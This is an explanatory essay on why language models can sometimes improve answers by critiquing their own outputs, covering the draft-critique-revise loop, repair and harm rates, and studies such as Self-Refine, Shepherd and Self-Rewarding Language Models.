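# Why Language Models Can Give Useful Feedback on Their Own Outputs, and When That Feedback Misleads

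## What self-feedback is and why it is puzzling

Self-feedback is a critique or score that a language model gives its own answer. People mostly use it to improve a model's answers without outside help. They ask for an answer, ask the same model what is wrong with it, and then ask for a new version. The new version is sometimes better and sometimes worse, and researchers still disagree about why it should ever be better.

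A language model continues text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, which produces a base model. Given a question, a base model may answer it, but it may also continue with more questions, because its training text includes lists of questions. After instruction tuning, which is further training on pairs of requests and good responses, the model usually does what users ask.

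A prompt is the text that a user or program gives the model. It can contain an instruction, a document, or a few worked examples of the task. Including such examples is called few-shot prompting. The model then computes a probability for every possible next token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, so sampling can produce different answers to the same prompt. Neither prompting nor decoding changes the model's internal parameters, so a critique can improve the next answer only as extra text in the prompt.

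### The loop

Write x for the task and M for the model. The loop then has three calls:

- draft: y₀ = M(x)
- critique: c = M(x, y₀)
- revision: y₁ = M(x, y₀, c)

M is the same model in every call. Only its input changes, including a short instruction (answer this, find the faults, write a better version). *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) gave the loop this general form, and it can run again with y₁ as the new draft. A revision prompt from *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) contains the question, the previous attempt and the critique, with instructions to write a new solution and to keep the original logic if the critique found no errors. Some systems skip the critique and just ask the model for an improved answer.

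In one problem from *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023), Heather buys two packs of four razors. A pack costs $4, the second pack is free, and she has a $2 coupon. The task is to find the cost of one razor. Google's PaLM 2 first counted the price of both packs, subtracted the coupon, and divided $6 by 8 to get 75 cents. When prompted to criticise that answer, the same model wrote that the second pack was free, so Heather had paid $2 for eight razors, or 25 cents each, and it judged the draft incorrect. Luo and colleagues were measuring critiques and did not ask for a revision, but a revision would only have had to copy the 25 cents from the critique.

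They had also sampled many answers to each question, and for this one the right answer came up 93% as often as the most common wrong one. So the model could already solve the problem, though not reliably, before anyone asked it to check anything.

### Four abilities under one name

In the razor critique, the model notices that something is wrong, locates the error (the total price), describes it (the free pack) and corrects it. The word "self-feedback" covers all four tasks, but a model can be good at one and poor at another.

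Language models are often poor at noticing their own errors. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions, then showed it each answer and asked whether the answer was correct. Gemma accepted 98% of its correct answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

To test whether models can locate errors, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions to tasks such as word sorting and multi-step arithmetic, and asked five models to name the first wrong step. GPT-4 did best, with 53% right. Human annotators with no special expertise agreed with one another almost perfectly on similar material. Tyen and colleagues then gave PaLM 2 the true location of its mistake, made it produce a different step there, and let it finish.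 This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, while restarting from a randomly chosen step corrected between 5% and 22%. Knowing where the mistake was therefore helped considerably, even though nobody told the model what was wrong.

Describing a fault is harder for models than detecting one, at least in the tests that Saunders, Yeh and colleagues ran at OpenAI for *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained models, as separate tasks, to judge whether an answer had flaws, to write a critique, and to revise an answer using a critique. They found no clear trend of the written critiques catching up with the yes-or-no judgments as models grew, and concluded that large models probably had relevant knowledge that they did not put into their critiques. One of their examples also shows that a critique can't always point to a fault's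 location, because an omission has no location in the draft. A model summarised a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, the critique objected that the summary left out that this was a video game, and the revision added Minecraft.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) reports the strangest mismatch between noticing errors and repairing them. On 500 of the harder problems from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school maths questions, GPT-3.5 flagged 82% of its own wrong solutions and repaired 27%. Claude 3 Haiku flagged 10% and repaired 29%. Both models are old now, and the 82% may overstate GPT-3.5's ability to spot errors, because Li tested noticing only on wrong solutions, where a model that called everything incorrect would have scored 100%. Haiku's figures are harder to explain. It repaired almost three times as many errors as it noticed, so it was probably solving the problems again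 and sometimes getting them right, rather than acting on a diagnosis.

### Where the feedback comes from

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines intrinsic self-correction as a model critiquing and revising its own output without outside information, tools or correct answers. External feedback comes from outside the model, such as an error message from a program it wrote, a retrieved document, a person's comment or another model's opinion. A coding agent that runs the tests, reads the failures and edits its code is using external feedback, even if it also writes its own critique of the code.

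External input is not always reliable. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) had Llama 3.2 solve 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again after seeing worked solutions from a weaker model, Mistral. Llama's accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. When Mistral was shown Llama's solutions instead, its accuracy rose from 35% to 85%.

An oracle label is the known correct answer, which an experimenter uses as outside information to tell the model whether its draft is right. The usual procedure stops the loop as soon as the draft is correct, so a correct draft is never revised and accuracy cannot fall. The label also leaks information about the answer. On a question with four options, each "wrong" rules out one option, and ruling out three reveals the answer. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, classes such experiments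 as unrealistic because nobody outside a laboratory has the labels. The results give some evidence about whether a model can repair wrong answers, but they don't show whether it can tell which of its answers are wrong.

### The puzzle

If a model can see the fault in its draft, why did it make it? And if it cannot, what is its feedback worth?

Saunders and colleagues observed in 2022 that a model which understands its flaws could perhaps have avoided them. Luo and colleagues put it more strongly, saying that a "flaw-aware model" would logically not produce the faulty output in the first place. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the main difficulty of self-critique as circularity. A critic that shares the writer's blind spots misses the errors that matter, and rereading will not supply a fact the model never learned.

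Kumaran and colleagues state the puzzle most precisely. Suppose a single internal signal determines both which answer the model gives and how confident it is in that answer. Under greedy decoding, which involves no randomness, the model outputs the highest-scoring answer. Its confidence in that answer is then the maximum by definition, so it could never conclude that it had erred. But on 7,227 questions, Gemma with greedy decoding improved from 75.5% correct on its first answers to 79.2% on its second. Some further evaluation must have contributed. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to human memory, where a person can fail to recall a name and still recognise that the one they came up with is wrong.

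The gain alone does not prove that the model contains a separate evaluator. The second prompt differs from the first, and this can change the most probable answer for many reasons. Kumaran and colleagues also looked for this signal inside the model, and their evidence bears on the question of what information a model contains but does not use.

*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) takes a human version of this problem from Maria Lasonen-Aarnio's discussion of climbers who double-check their equipment. A climber who double-checked only after making a mistake would save a lot of time, but she would have to be sensitive to a mistake she had missed. Agolli replies that this reasoning conflates three kinds of information: what a system contains, what it uses when it settles on an answer, and what it can draw on when it judges itself. If these differ, the first half of the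 puzzle is much weaker, because a model could contain the information it needs to avoid an error, fail to use it in the draft, and use it in the critique.

But the draft can also rest on information that the critic lacks. Agolli imagines an agent that has reached 1,000 conclusions, of which 100 are well-founded, though a generally reliable reviewer has warned against every one. The agent's self-assessment classifies 920 of the 1,000 correctly. An internal signal that the self-assessment cannot access leads the agent to stand by 140 of its conclusions. The self-assessment rejects 101 of those 140, but 57 of the 101 are well-founded. A critic that is right 92% of the time overall is therefore wrong in most cases where it would overrule the agent. Agolli does not claim that any current system works like this. The case shows that a critic's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether to follow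 it, because what matters is its accuracy when it disagrees with the draft.

Researchers have proposed four answers to the puzzle:

- Criticising is one more instruction that the model has learned to follow, and it can follow it for its own text as for anyone else's.
- The model holds knowledge that its first answer does not use, and the request for a critique brings some of it out.
- Checking an answer is easier than producing one, so a model can fail at the second and still manage the first.
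- Much of the gain has little to do with criticism and comes from the second prompt, which adds information about the task, or from the extra computation.

These explanations are compatible, and different tasks may well call for different ones. Whichever is right, whether revision helps depends partly on how many errors it fixes and how many it introduces.

### The arithmetic of repair and harm

For a set of questions with definite right answers, let a be the share of drafts that are right. The repair rate r is the share of wrong drafts that revision makes right, and the harm rate h is the share of right drafts that revision makes wrong.

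After revision, the correct answers come from two places. Of the drafts that were right, a share 1 − h survives, which contributes a(1 − h). Of the drafts that were wrong, a share r gets repaired, which contributes (1 − a)r. So

new accuracy = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)r.

Subtracting a leaves a change of (1 − a)r − ah. That is positive only if

r/h > a/(1 − a).

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, stated the formula in an equivalent form. It is bookkeeping and holds for any revision procedure whatever. What makes it useful is how steeply the right-hand side climbs. Here is a procedure that repairs 30% of wrong drafts and harms 10% of right ones, so that r/h is 3:

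| Accuracy of drafts | r/h needed to break even | Accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 60% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 66% |
| 75% | 3 | 75% |
| 90% | 9 | 84% |
| 95% | 19 | 87% |

The same procedure raises accuracy by six points for a model that starts at 60% and lowers it by six for one that starts at 90%. Reitich points out that for a model at 95%, a harm rate above 1/19 (about 5.3% of correct answers) lowers overall accuracy even if the procedure fixes every error.

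The threshold is also the ratio a model would reach on average by discarding its draft and answering again from scratch. If its chance of success on each question is the same as before, accuracy stays at a on average, so r/h must equal a/(1 − a). Exceeding the threshold therefore means doing better than a blind second attempt. A respectable repair rate proves nothing by itself, since a model that did not read its draft would have one too.

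Repeating the loop does not solve the problem. If r and h stay the same from round to round, accuracy moves towards r/(r + h), whatever its starting point. With the rates in the table, that limit is 75%. A model at 60% rises to 66%, then 69.6%, then 71.8%, while a model at 90% falls towards 75%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives an upper bound on accuracy from this assumption and reports tests that support it. In later rounds, r might fall because the easy errors have already been fixed, which would lower the limit.

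Measured rates fit the formula, and they show that a model can repair more of its wrong answers than another model does and still gain less from revision. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted every change of answer for a range of open models. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Llama-3.1-70B repaired 35.0% of its wrong answers and harmed only 5.4% of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell by 1.1 points. Because it started at 89%, its repair rate had to be about 8.4 times its harm rate to break even, and it was only 6.4 times. Olmo-3.1-32B repaired only 20.7% of its wrong answers, but it harmed just 1.4% of its right ones and gained 1.7 points.

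On GSM8K, the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B had a repair rate of 35.0%, the same as its larger sibling on BoolQ, and a harm rate of 19.1%, more than three times its sibling's. It still gained 25.5 points because only 17.4% of its first answers were right, which shows that a large gain from revision can simply reflect poor first answers. The 17.4% is suspiciously low, since Llama3-8B, an older model of the same size, scored 71.0% on GSM8K in tests by Yang and colleagues. The low score probably owes more to how Zhang's set-up elicited or read the first answers than to what the model can do.

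Even accurate feedback can lower a model's accuracy when nearly all of its answers are already right. Tyen and colleagues told PaLM 2 exactly where its mistake was on puzzles about tracking shuffled objects. It corrected 44% of its wrong answers but changed 7% of its right answers to wrong ones (a solution can contain a faulty step and still reach the right answer). They calculated that these rates would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but would lower it from 99% to 92.8%.

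A user also cannot simply choose a high r and a low h. Yang and colleagues tried three revision prompts on Llama3-8B and averaged the results over GSM8K, BoolQ and a general-knowledge test. When they just asked the question again, the model repaired 29% of wrong answers and harmed 9% of right ones. With a prompt that stressed confidence in correct answers, both figures fell, to 15% and 4%. When they told the model to look for errors, both rose, to 49% and 32%. The ratio of r to h for that last prompt was about 1.5, against more than 3 for the other two, so on these averages it would improve accuracy only for a model whose drafts were right less than about 60% of the time.

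## The case that critique is a form of instruction following

The simplest answer to the puzzle is that self-feedback needs no special explanation. A model that can translate or shorten a paragraph on request can also criticise one on request, and it hardly matters that the paragraph is its own. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. A request for a critique is an instruction with a text attached.
2. Instruction-tuned models carry out many instructions that nobody trained them on.
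3. It makes no difference who wrote the attached text.
4. So a model needs no separate ability to criticise its own work.

A request for a critique is an instruction. When Madaan and colleagues wanted feedback on a program's readability, they gave the model the program and asked for one suggestion, adding that it should not fix the code. A request for a summary would have had the same form. The critique then acts as an instruction for the revision. In another of their examples, the model wrote that a program was slow because it used six nested loops to try every combination of coins, and the revision replaced the loops with a faster method. On this view, the model follows three instructions in a row, to draft, critique and revise, and its own critique is part of the third.

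In 2021, two research groups, led by Victor Sanh and Jason Wei, found evidence that instruction tuning carries over to new kinds of instruction. They kept whole categories of tasks out of the training data and then tested their models on them. Nobody outside OpenAI could run the same check on OpenAI's models, which most of the early self-feedback experiments used. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021) avoided the company's first Instruct models because OpenAI had not disclosed what it trained them on, or whether it had held back any kind of task. ChatGPT may have seen thousands of requests for criticism in training. If so, it was trained directly to critique, and its critiques are not evidence that a model can gain this skill from training on other tasks.

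Some transfer is plausible anyway, because a base model has probably read many critiques before any tuning. People often criticise one another's writing online, for example by explaining on Stack Exchange or Reddit why an answer is wrong. *Shepherd* (Wang, Yu et al., 2023) used such replies to train a model that writes critiques.

The premise that best explains self-feedback is that by the time a model writes its critique, its own draft is text in the prompt like any other. If the model treats that draft as it would someone else's text, its ability to find faults in its own writing is no more surprising than its ability to find them in another writer's. Experiments are needed to test whether models do treat the two alike.

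### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that critique is instruction following can mean at least three things, and the evidence treats them very differently.

- Sufficiency: a model that follows instructions well can give useful critiques, and it needs nothing else. If this is right, critiques should fail mainly when the model misunderstands the request, for instance by ignoring the required format. An obedient model that writes confident, well-formed and wrong critiques would refute it.
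- Necessity: a model that cannot follow instructions cannot give feedback or use it. If this is right, base models should gain nothing from the loop, however cleverly someone prompts them.
- Elicitation: the ability comes from pretraining, and instruction tuning only makes it available on request. If this is right, a base model should show the ability once a few examples have made the task clear. A base model and its instruction-tuned version should then be about equally good at it.

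OpenAI's description of its first Instruct models fits elicitation. According to its website, they "share our base GPT-3 models' ability to understand and generate natural language" but are better at following instructions. However, this is a company's description of its own product, and it concerns language in general rather than criticism.

An ability can be necessary for a task without being sufficient. A person must be able to read to referee a mathematics paper, but most people who can read would be hopeless referees.

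### What Self-Refine found

*Self-Refine* (Madaan et al.), the best-known evidence for self-feedback, tested a feedback and revision loop on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Each run kept earlier attempts in the prompt and lasted up to four rounds, but could stop early if the feedback included no improvements to make. For most tasks, the prompts contained worked examples of both steps, with or without instructions.

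GPT-4's results were:

| Task | Measure | Without feedback | With self-feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite a review with the opposite sentiment | Preferred by judge | 3.8% | 36.2% |
| Reply in a conversation | Preferred by judge | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Make a program faster | Programs optimised | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| Make a program more readable | Readability score | 27.4% | 56.2% |
| Solve maths problems from GSM8K | Problems solved | 92.9% | 93.1% |
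| Invent an acronym for a title | Preferred by judge | 30.4% | 56.0% |
| Write a sentence using 20 to 30 given concepts | Concepts covered | 15.0% | 45.0% |

Where a judge chose between the two versions, the remaining cases were ties. Six of the seven gains are statistically significant. The exception is mathematics, where the gain of 0.2 points is far smaller than the margin of error.

The judge was GPT-4 itself, which is not ideal. Human judges also preferred the revisions, but they were the researchers themselves. They compared 150 pairs for each of three tasks without knowing which version was which, and chose the self-refined version by 75% to 21% for reviews, 48% to 20% for conversation and 45% to 12% for acronyms.

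The tasks with large gains have standards that fit in a sentence or two, and the model only has to check its text against them. In the task with 20 to 30 concepts, the feedback step is to name the concepts missing from the sentence. In the conversation task, the model scores its reply on ten qualities listed in the prompt, such as being specific and engaging. This kind of checking is close to ordinary instruction following, and it would be surprising if a model could do the task but not the check.

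The review task shows this even more clearly. According to an automatic classifier, GPT-3.5's drafts already had the right sentiment 100% of the time when the target was positive and 92% of the time when it was negative. With self-feedback, the figures were 100% and 93.6%, so the loop corrected hardly any failures. It mostly made reviews that were already positive or negative more emphatic, following the instructions in the feedback. For example, "The food was disappointing" became "The food was utterly terrible".

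Madaan and colleagues also tested whether the content of the feedback mattered. On the review task, they replaced the model's specific feedback, which picked out phrases to change, with a bare message that something was wrong. The revised reviews won 85% of comparisons on sentiment with specific feedback and 73% with the bare message. On how dramatic the writing was, they won 80% and 59%. In a test on making programs faster, they compared revision with and without feedback. The model optimised 9.7% of programs on its first attempt, 10.4% after two rounds of revision without feedback, and 15.6% after two rounds with it.

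Specific feedback therefore helped, though the bare message did surprisingly well on sentiment. The instruction-following account easily explains why specificity helps. A model that follows instructions will do more with "Replace the phrase 'worth considering', which sounds ambivalent" than with "something is wrong", because the first is a better instruction.

Following one piece of advice can also undo another. When the model was inventing acronyms, it scored each attempt out of 25 on criteria such as pronunciation, spelling and relevance. One series went from USTACCSF (11 points) to TACC-SIM (17), then TACCSF (12), then TACC-SIMF (17). Madaan and colleagues therefore kept the attempt with the highest score instead of the last one, which helps only if the model's scores are accurate.

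Their analysis of failures is harder to reconcile with the sufficiency claim. They read 35 successes and 35 failures from the program-speed and mathematics tasks. In 33% of the failures the feedback put the error in the wrong place, and in 61% it proposed an unsuitable fix. The remaining 6%, or about two cases, were failures to carry out good feedback. The models failed mainly because they had written bad instructions for themselves, not because they couldn't follow instructions.

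In 33% of the successes, the revision was correct even though the feedback was partly wrong. The model must not have followed all of the feedback in those cases, which is a problem for any account in which revision works by following the critique.

### Vicuna and the case for necessity

Madaan and colleagues also tried the loop with a weaker model, Vicuna-13B, and it failed. Vicuna is a version of Meta's LLaMA-13B that its developers trained further on conversations from the web. It wrote reasonable drafts but could not follow the feedback format. When the researchers supplied correct feedback, it often repeated its old answer or made up a conversation between a user and an assistant.

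In one case Vicuna had to turn "The food was amazing, I loved it!!" into a negative review. Its first draft did this correctly ("The food was terrible, I hated it!!"). It then wrote empty feedback, which crashed the program running the experiment. On the next attempt it complained about the food at the Trop, a Las Vegas hotel that appeared only in the worked examples. After another round of feedback, it recommended the Trop to travellers on a budget.

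Vicuna's failure is weak evidence that a model has to follow instructions to benefit from self-feedback. Vicuna differs from GPT-4 in size, pretraining data and overall ability, and any of these could explain the failure. Madaan and colleagues suspected that training on conversations had left Vicuna bad at learning from examples in the prompt, which is a different skill from following an instruction. They also gave Vicuna the same prompts as the other models, and said it might need its own.

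A few months after *Self-Refine*, *Democratizing LLMs* (Shashidhar, Chinta and colleagues, 2023) dropped the worked examples and just told the model to reflect on its response, considering correctness, clarity, depth and relevance, and then to improve it. On 80 varied questions, with GPT-4 as judge, Vicuna-13B went from 94.5% of ChatGPT's score to 101.7% after one round. Some of this gain may not be real improvement, because revisions tended to be longer than drafts and a judge may reward length. On questions that call for a rough numerical estimate, where padding helps less, Vicuna's score fell from 92.5% to 85.7%. Still, Vicuna could critique and revise its own answers with these simpler prompts, so it probably failed in *Self-Refine* because it couldn't work from that style of prompt.

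Shashidhar and colleagues also made a somewhat better, though unplanned, comparison between two models with seven billion parameters each. Vicuna-7B rose from 89.3% to 99.8% of ChatGPT's score, while Airoboros-7B slipped from 86.2% to 85.3%, even though Airoboros had the higher average on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They blamed its poor instruction following, which they traced to training on synthetic data instead of real users' requests. When asked for an improved answer, it would describe how to improve the answer. This supports a modest version of the necessity claim, but it is only one pair of models, and the researchers found the explanation after seeing the result.

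### Codex and other models without instruction tuning

If a base model improved its outputs using its own feedback, that would show that instruction tuning isn't necessary for useful self-feedback. *Self-Refine* may contain such a case. For some of the programming tasks, Madaan and colleagues used Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, and its outputs also improved.

Codex was probably a base model, but OpenAI published too little to be sure. *Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Code Generation* (2023) classes the version called code-davinci-002 as a standard language model, its term for a base model. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) agrees, and describes the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 as a later model built on top of it. A blog post called *GPT Lineage*, a weaker source than the two papers, instead describes code-davinci-002 as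 the result of combining Codex with instruction tuning.

If Codex was not trained to follow instructions, the prompts explain how it could still critique code. Each example for speeding up programs shows a slow program, then a comment asking why the code is slow, an explanation, and a comment announcing the improved version. Codex was trained on billions of lines of public code, including comments, so it could continue this pattern just by predicting what comes next in such a file.

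So the strict necessity claim is probably false. The model must still somehow grasp what the user wants, but examples can convey this as well as instructions can. Madaan and colleagues similarly list among their method's limits that the model needs enough ability either to learn from examples or to follow instructions. That condition is sensible, but it applies to nearly everything people do with language models, so it tells us little about criticism.

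Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) made a cleaner comparison in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, testing GPT-3 and its instruction-tuned counterpart InstructGPT at four sizes. Each model received a sentence with up to ten offensive words and feedback specifying up to three of them to remove. The revision counted as correct only if it matched the target sentence exactly.

| Approximate parameters | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
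|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| 6.7 billion | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 175 billion | 38.5% | 35.6% |

Only the largest models used the feedback with any regularity, and even they failed more often than not. Instruction tuning gave no consistent advantage. Elicitation predicts this pattern, at least for using feedback, because it holds that the ability comes with a larger pretrained model and that tuning adds little once the task is clear. The result also shows that being able to follow instructions is different from having had instruction tuning. Removing particular words from a sentence on request is a very direct test of instruction following, and GPT-3 without instruction tuning did as well as the model trained to follow instructions.

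The models did not write any of this feedback, so the experiment does not test whether they can criticise. A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing this. Scheurer and colleagues wrote feedback on summaries of Reddit posts, had the largest InstructGPT produce 20 revisions of each summary, and kept the revision most similar to the feedback. That revision addressed at least one point from the feedback 72% of the time. When they asked the model to improve a summary without showing it the feedback, the revision addressed at least one of the same points only 15% of the time.

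InstructGPT could fix what people disliked about its summaries once they told it what that was, but when it was only asked to improve a summary, it usually changed something else. Explicitly asking for a critique might have helped, but the gap is large, and the failures in *Self-Refine* also arose in producing the criticism. These models were much better at acting on good criticism than at coming up with it.

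### Complying is not the same as being right

One of Airoboros's answers illustrates the main objection to the sufficiency claim. The question was how many lightning strikes hit the Earth each day. The draft assumed 2,000 thunderstorms at any moment, each producing 100 flashes an hour, with half of the flashes reaching the ground, which works out to 2.4 million strikes a day. The draft gave 3,000, mainly because it left out the number of storms when multiplying.

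Airoboros then criticised the draft as instructed, commenting on its accuracy, clarity and method and calling the answer "accurate and well-reasoned". This critique satisfies the request, since it has the right form, sticks to the subject and covers the qualities the prompt listed. Shashidhar and colleagues printed the example because the revision that followed was a mess, and they described the critique as confirming that the draft was correct.

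The argument from instruction following uses "carry out" in two senses. Models do carry out many instructions nobody trained them on, in the sense that they produce the kind of text the instruction asks for. But this shows only that a model asked for a critique will produce something that looks like one. To show that the critique will be correct, "carry out" would have to mean doing the task correctly, and in that sense the premise is false, because a model that follows instructions still can't prove every theorem it is told to prove.

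For many requests, understanding the task is most of what it takes to complete it. A model that tries to write a more enthusiastic review, for example, will nearly always succeed. But a model can completely understand a request to find an error in a calculation and still not see the error.

The results for mathematics in *Self-Refine* fit this well. For 94% of the problems, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. But only 74.8% of its drafts were right, so about 25% were wrong. Even if the other 6% were all wrong answers, ChatGPT approved about three quarters of its errors. After revision, its accuracy went from 74.8% to 75.0%.

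Preventing the model from changing correct answers was not enough either. When Madaan and colleagues did this with oracle labels, ChatGPT reached 76.2%, repairing about one in eighteen of its wrong answers. The label determines whether to revise, but the critique still has to identify the mistake, and ChatGPT's critiques seldom did. GPT-3.5 improved somewhat more with the labels, from 64.1% to 68.9%, after gaining nothing without them.

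Wang and colleagues found the same tendency outside mathematics. They compared several critics on answers to 352 questions, most of them about common sense, everyday physics and popular misconceptions. One critic, Alpaca-7B, was a LLaMA-7B model tuned on 52,000 examples of instruction following, and it wrote positive feedback on nearly every answer. For example, one question asked for great investments with no risk at all, and Alpaca described an answer recommending the stock market, mutual funds, bonds and real estate as well structured and comprehensive.

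Human raters scored the critiques from 1 to 7, where 4 or more meant the critique at least reached the right verdict on the answer. Alpaca's average was between 2.6 and 3.0 on all seven sets of questions, and most of its critiques got the verdict wrong.

Wang and colleagues trained their own model, Shepherd, from the same LLaMA-7B base as Alpaca, using about 8,000 critiques from online forums and paid annotators. Shepherd averaged between 4.3 and 4.8, and human raters preferred its critiques to Alpaca's 72% of the time. Because the two models share a base, this is a much better comparison than Vicuna against GPT-4. It comes close to refuting the claim that general instruction tuning is enough for useful critique, at least for small models of that period. Alpaca, which had only that tuning, would criticise on request, but its critiques were usually wrong.

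A defender could reply that Alpaca did not follow the instruction, but this would make the theory true by definition. Someone who asks for the faults in an answer does want the actual faults, and a critic that praises bad financial advice has not provided them. But if following an instruction to criticise includes getting the criticism right, then saying that good critics are good at following instructions no longer explains how a model gets the criticism right.

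Shepherd fits the elicitation explanation less easily than it first appears to. LLaMA-7B may already have been able to tell good answers from bad, with Shepherd's 8,000 training examples only teaching it to express those judgments and Alpaca's training teaching it to be agreeable. The small number of examples suggests this, since SelFee, another LLaMA-7B critic, was trained on 178,000 examples generated by ChatGPT, and human raters still preferred Shepherd's critiques 60% of the time. But the critiques in Shepherd's training data may also have taught it something new about what goes wrong in answers, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. Separating them would require testing how well plain LLaMA-7B can judge answers when its prompt includes examples.

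The objection applies to graders as well as critics. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 score the critiques on the same scale, with instructions to check first whether each verdict was right. GPT-4 gave Alpaca an average of 4.7, as if most of Alpaca's verdicts had been correct. GPT-4 was far more capable than Alpaca and produced the scores in the form requested, but it still accepted critiques that people could see were wrong. The same problem applies to *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), which trains a model to judge its own answers as one more instruction-following task.

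### What later models changed

All of these models are obsolete, and some results were out of date within a year or so. In 2022, a model needed about 175 billion parameters to use feedback even 40% of the time on an easy task. By late 2023, Vicuna-7B could write a critique and revise its answer accordingly. The size threshold that Scheurer and colleagues found was specific to GPT-3 and its relatives, and failures like Vicuna's, where the model loses track of its task, are no longer the main obstacle.

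GPT-4 already solved 93% of the GSM8K math problems without feedback, so a stronger model will nearly always be right when it reports that everything looks good. Harder problems are needed to test whether it can tell when it is wrong.

The improvement is less impressive there. Gemma 3 27B had no difficulty following Kumaran and colleagues' request to say whether an answer was correct, yet it accepted most of its own wrong answers. It is a mid-sized open model, and the strongest current models may do better, but its results show that several years of progress in instruction following were not enough to make it a reliable critic.

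Better instruction following can even make critique less useful. When Llama3-8B changed many correct answers to wrong ones under Yang and colleagues' prompt to look for errors, it was following that prompt. A model that finds faults because it was asked to is following instructions very well, but its critique depends more on the prompt than on the draft.

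## How training changes a model's ability to judge

If criticism is just another instruction, a model that gets better at following instructions should also get better at judging answers, even without being trained to judge. People who use models as judges often assume something like this. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), models' skill at following instructions is one reason to think they can evaluate text without extra training, and *Do Before You Judge* (2025) notes that people often choose a judge by how well it answers questions itself.

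Judging is narrower than criticising, because a judge only has to score or compare answers. But judging is easier to measure, and a model that can't tell a good answer from a bad one is unlikely to write useful critiques. The best-known evidence comes from *Self-Rewarding Language Models* by Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), who wanted a model to supply its own training signal and measured how well it judged after each stage of training.

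### The self-rewarding method

Developers often train chat models with a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answers people will prefer and stays fixed while the chat model improves. Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, first trained a model on answers that the model itself had criticised and revised, then used AI feedback to build a reward model, which also stayed fixed. Yuan and colleagues later had the chat model score its own answers throughout training.

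"Self-Rewarding Language Models" started from the base model Llama 2 70B and two sets of seed data from Open Assistant, a public collection of requests with answers that people wrote and ranked. The first set contained 3,200 requests with top-ranked answers, and it taught the model to respond to users. The second contained 1,630 examples of judging, each with a request, an answer, scoring instructions and a short evaluation that ended in a score.

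Open Assistant has human rankings but no written evaluations, so Yuan and colleagues had a model trained only on the first set write them, and kept the evaluations whose scores agreed with the rankings.

Under the judging prompt, an answer can earn up to five points. It earns one for being relevant, a second for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering the question's basic elements usefully. The fourth is for being clear, well organised and written as an AI assistant would write it, and the fifth is for showing expert knowledge and containing nothing superfluous. The model justifies its score in up to 100 words and then states the total.

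After ordinary training on both sets, each further round went as follows:

1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote new requests in the style of the seed data.
2. The model in training sampled four answers to each request.
3. It scored each answer three times with the judging prompt, and Yuan and colleagues averaged the scores.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest scores became a preference pair, unless they tied.
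5. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained the model on these pairs, and the new model started the next round.

DPO makes a model more likely to write the preferred answer and less likely to write the rejected one, without a separate reward model. For a request x with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, it minimises

−log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] ).

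Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before the round, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of y⁺, relative to the frozen copy, by more than that of y⁻. The constant β, which was 0.1 here, controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy.

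The first round of DPO used 3,964 pairs of answers and the second used 6,942. None of the pairs contained a judgement, so any improvement in judging was a side effect.

### What the agreement figures show

Yuan and colleagues tested how well models judge answers using Open Assistant rankings kept out of training, which covered about 190 requests with an average of nearly three answers each. Kendall correlation, in the last column, is the share of answer pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It runs from −1 to 1, and random scores would average 0.

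| Training so far | Pairs in the human order | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction data only | 65.1% | 0.233 |
| Instruction data and judging examples | 78.7% | 0.253 |
| After one round of DPO | 80.4% | 0.315 |
| After two rounds of DPO | 81.7% | 0.324 |

Llama 2 fine-tuned only on instruction data judged somewhat better than chance. The table does not include Llama 2 before any tuning, so the instruction data may have created this ability or only made an existing ability usable.

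The last two rows matter most because the model kept improving as a judge without new judging data. Yuan and colleagues hypothesize that it was getting better at following instructions in general, which also made it a better judge. Its answers did improve, though the experiment doesn't show that this general improvement caused the better judging. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model's answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's in 9.9% of comparisons before DPO, 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two.

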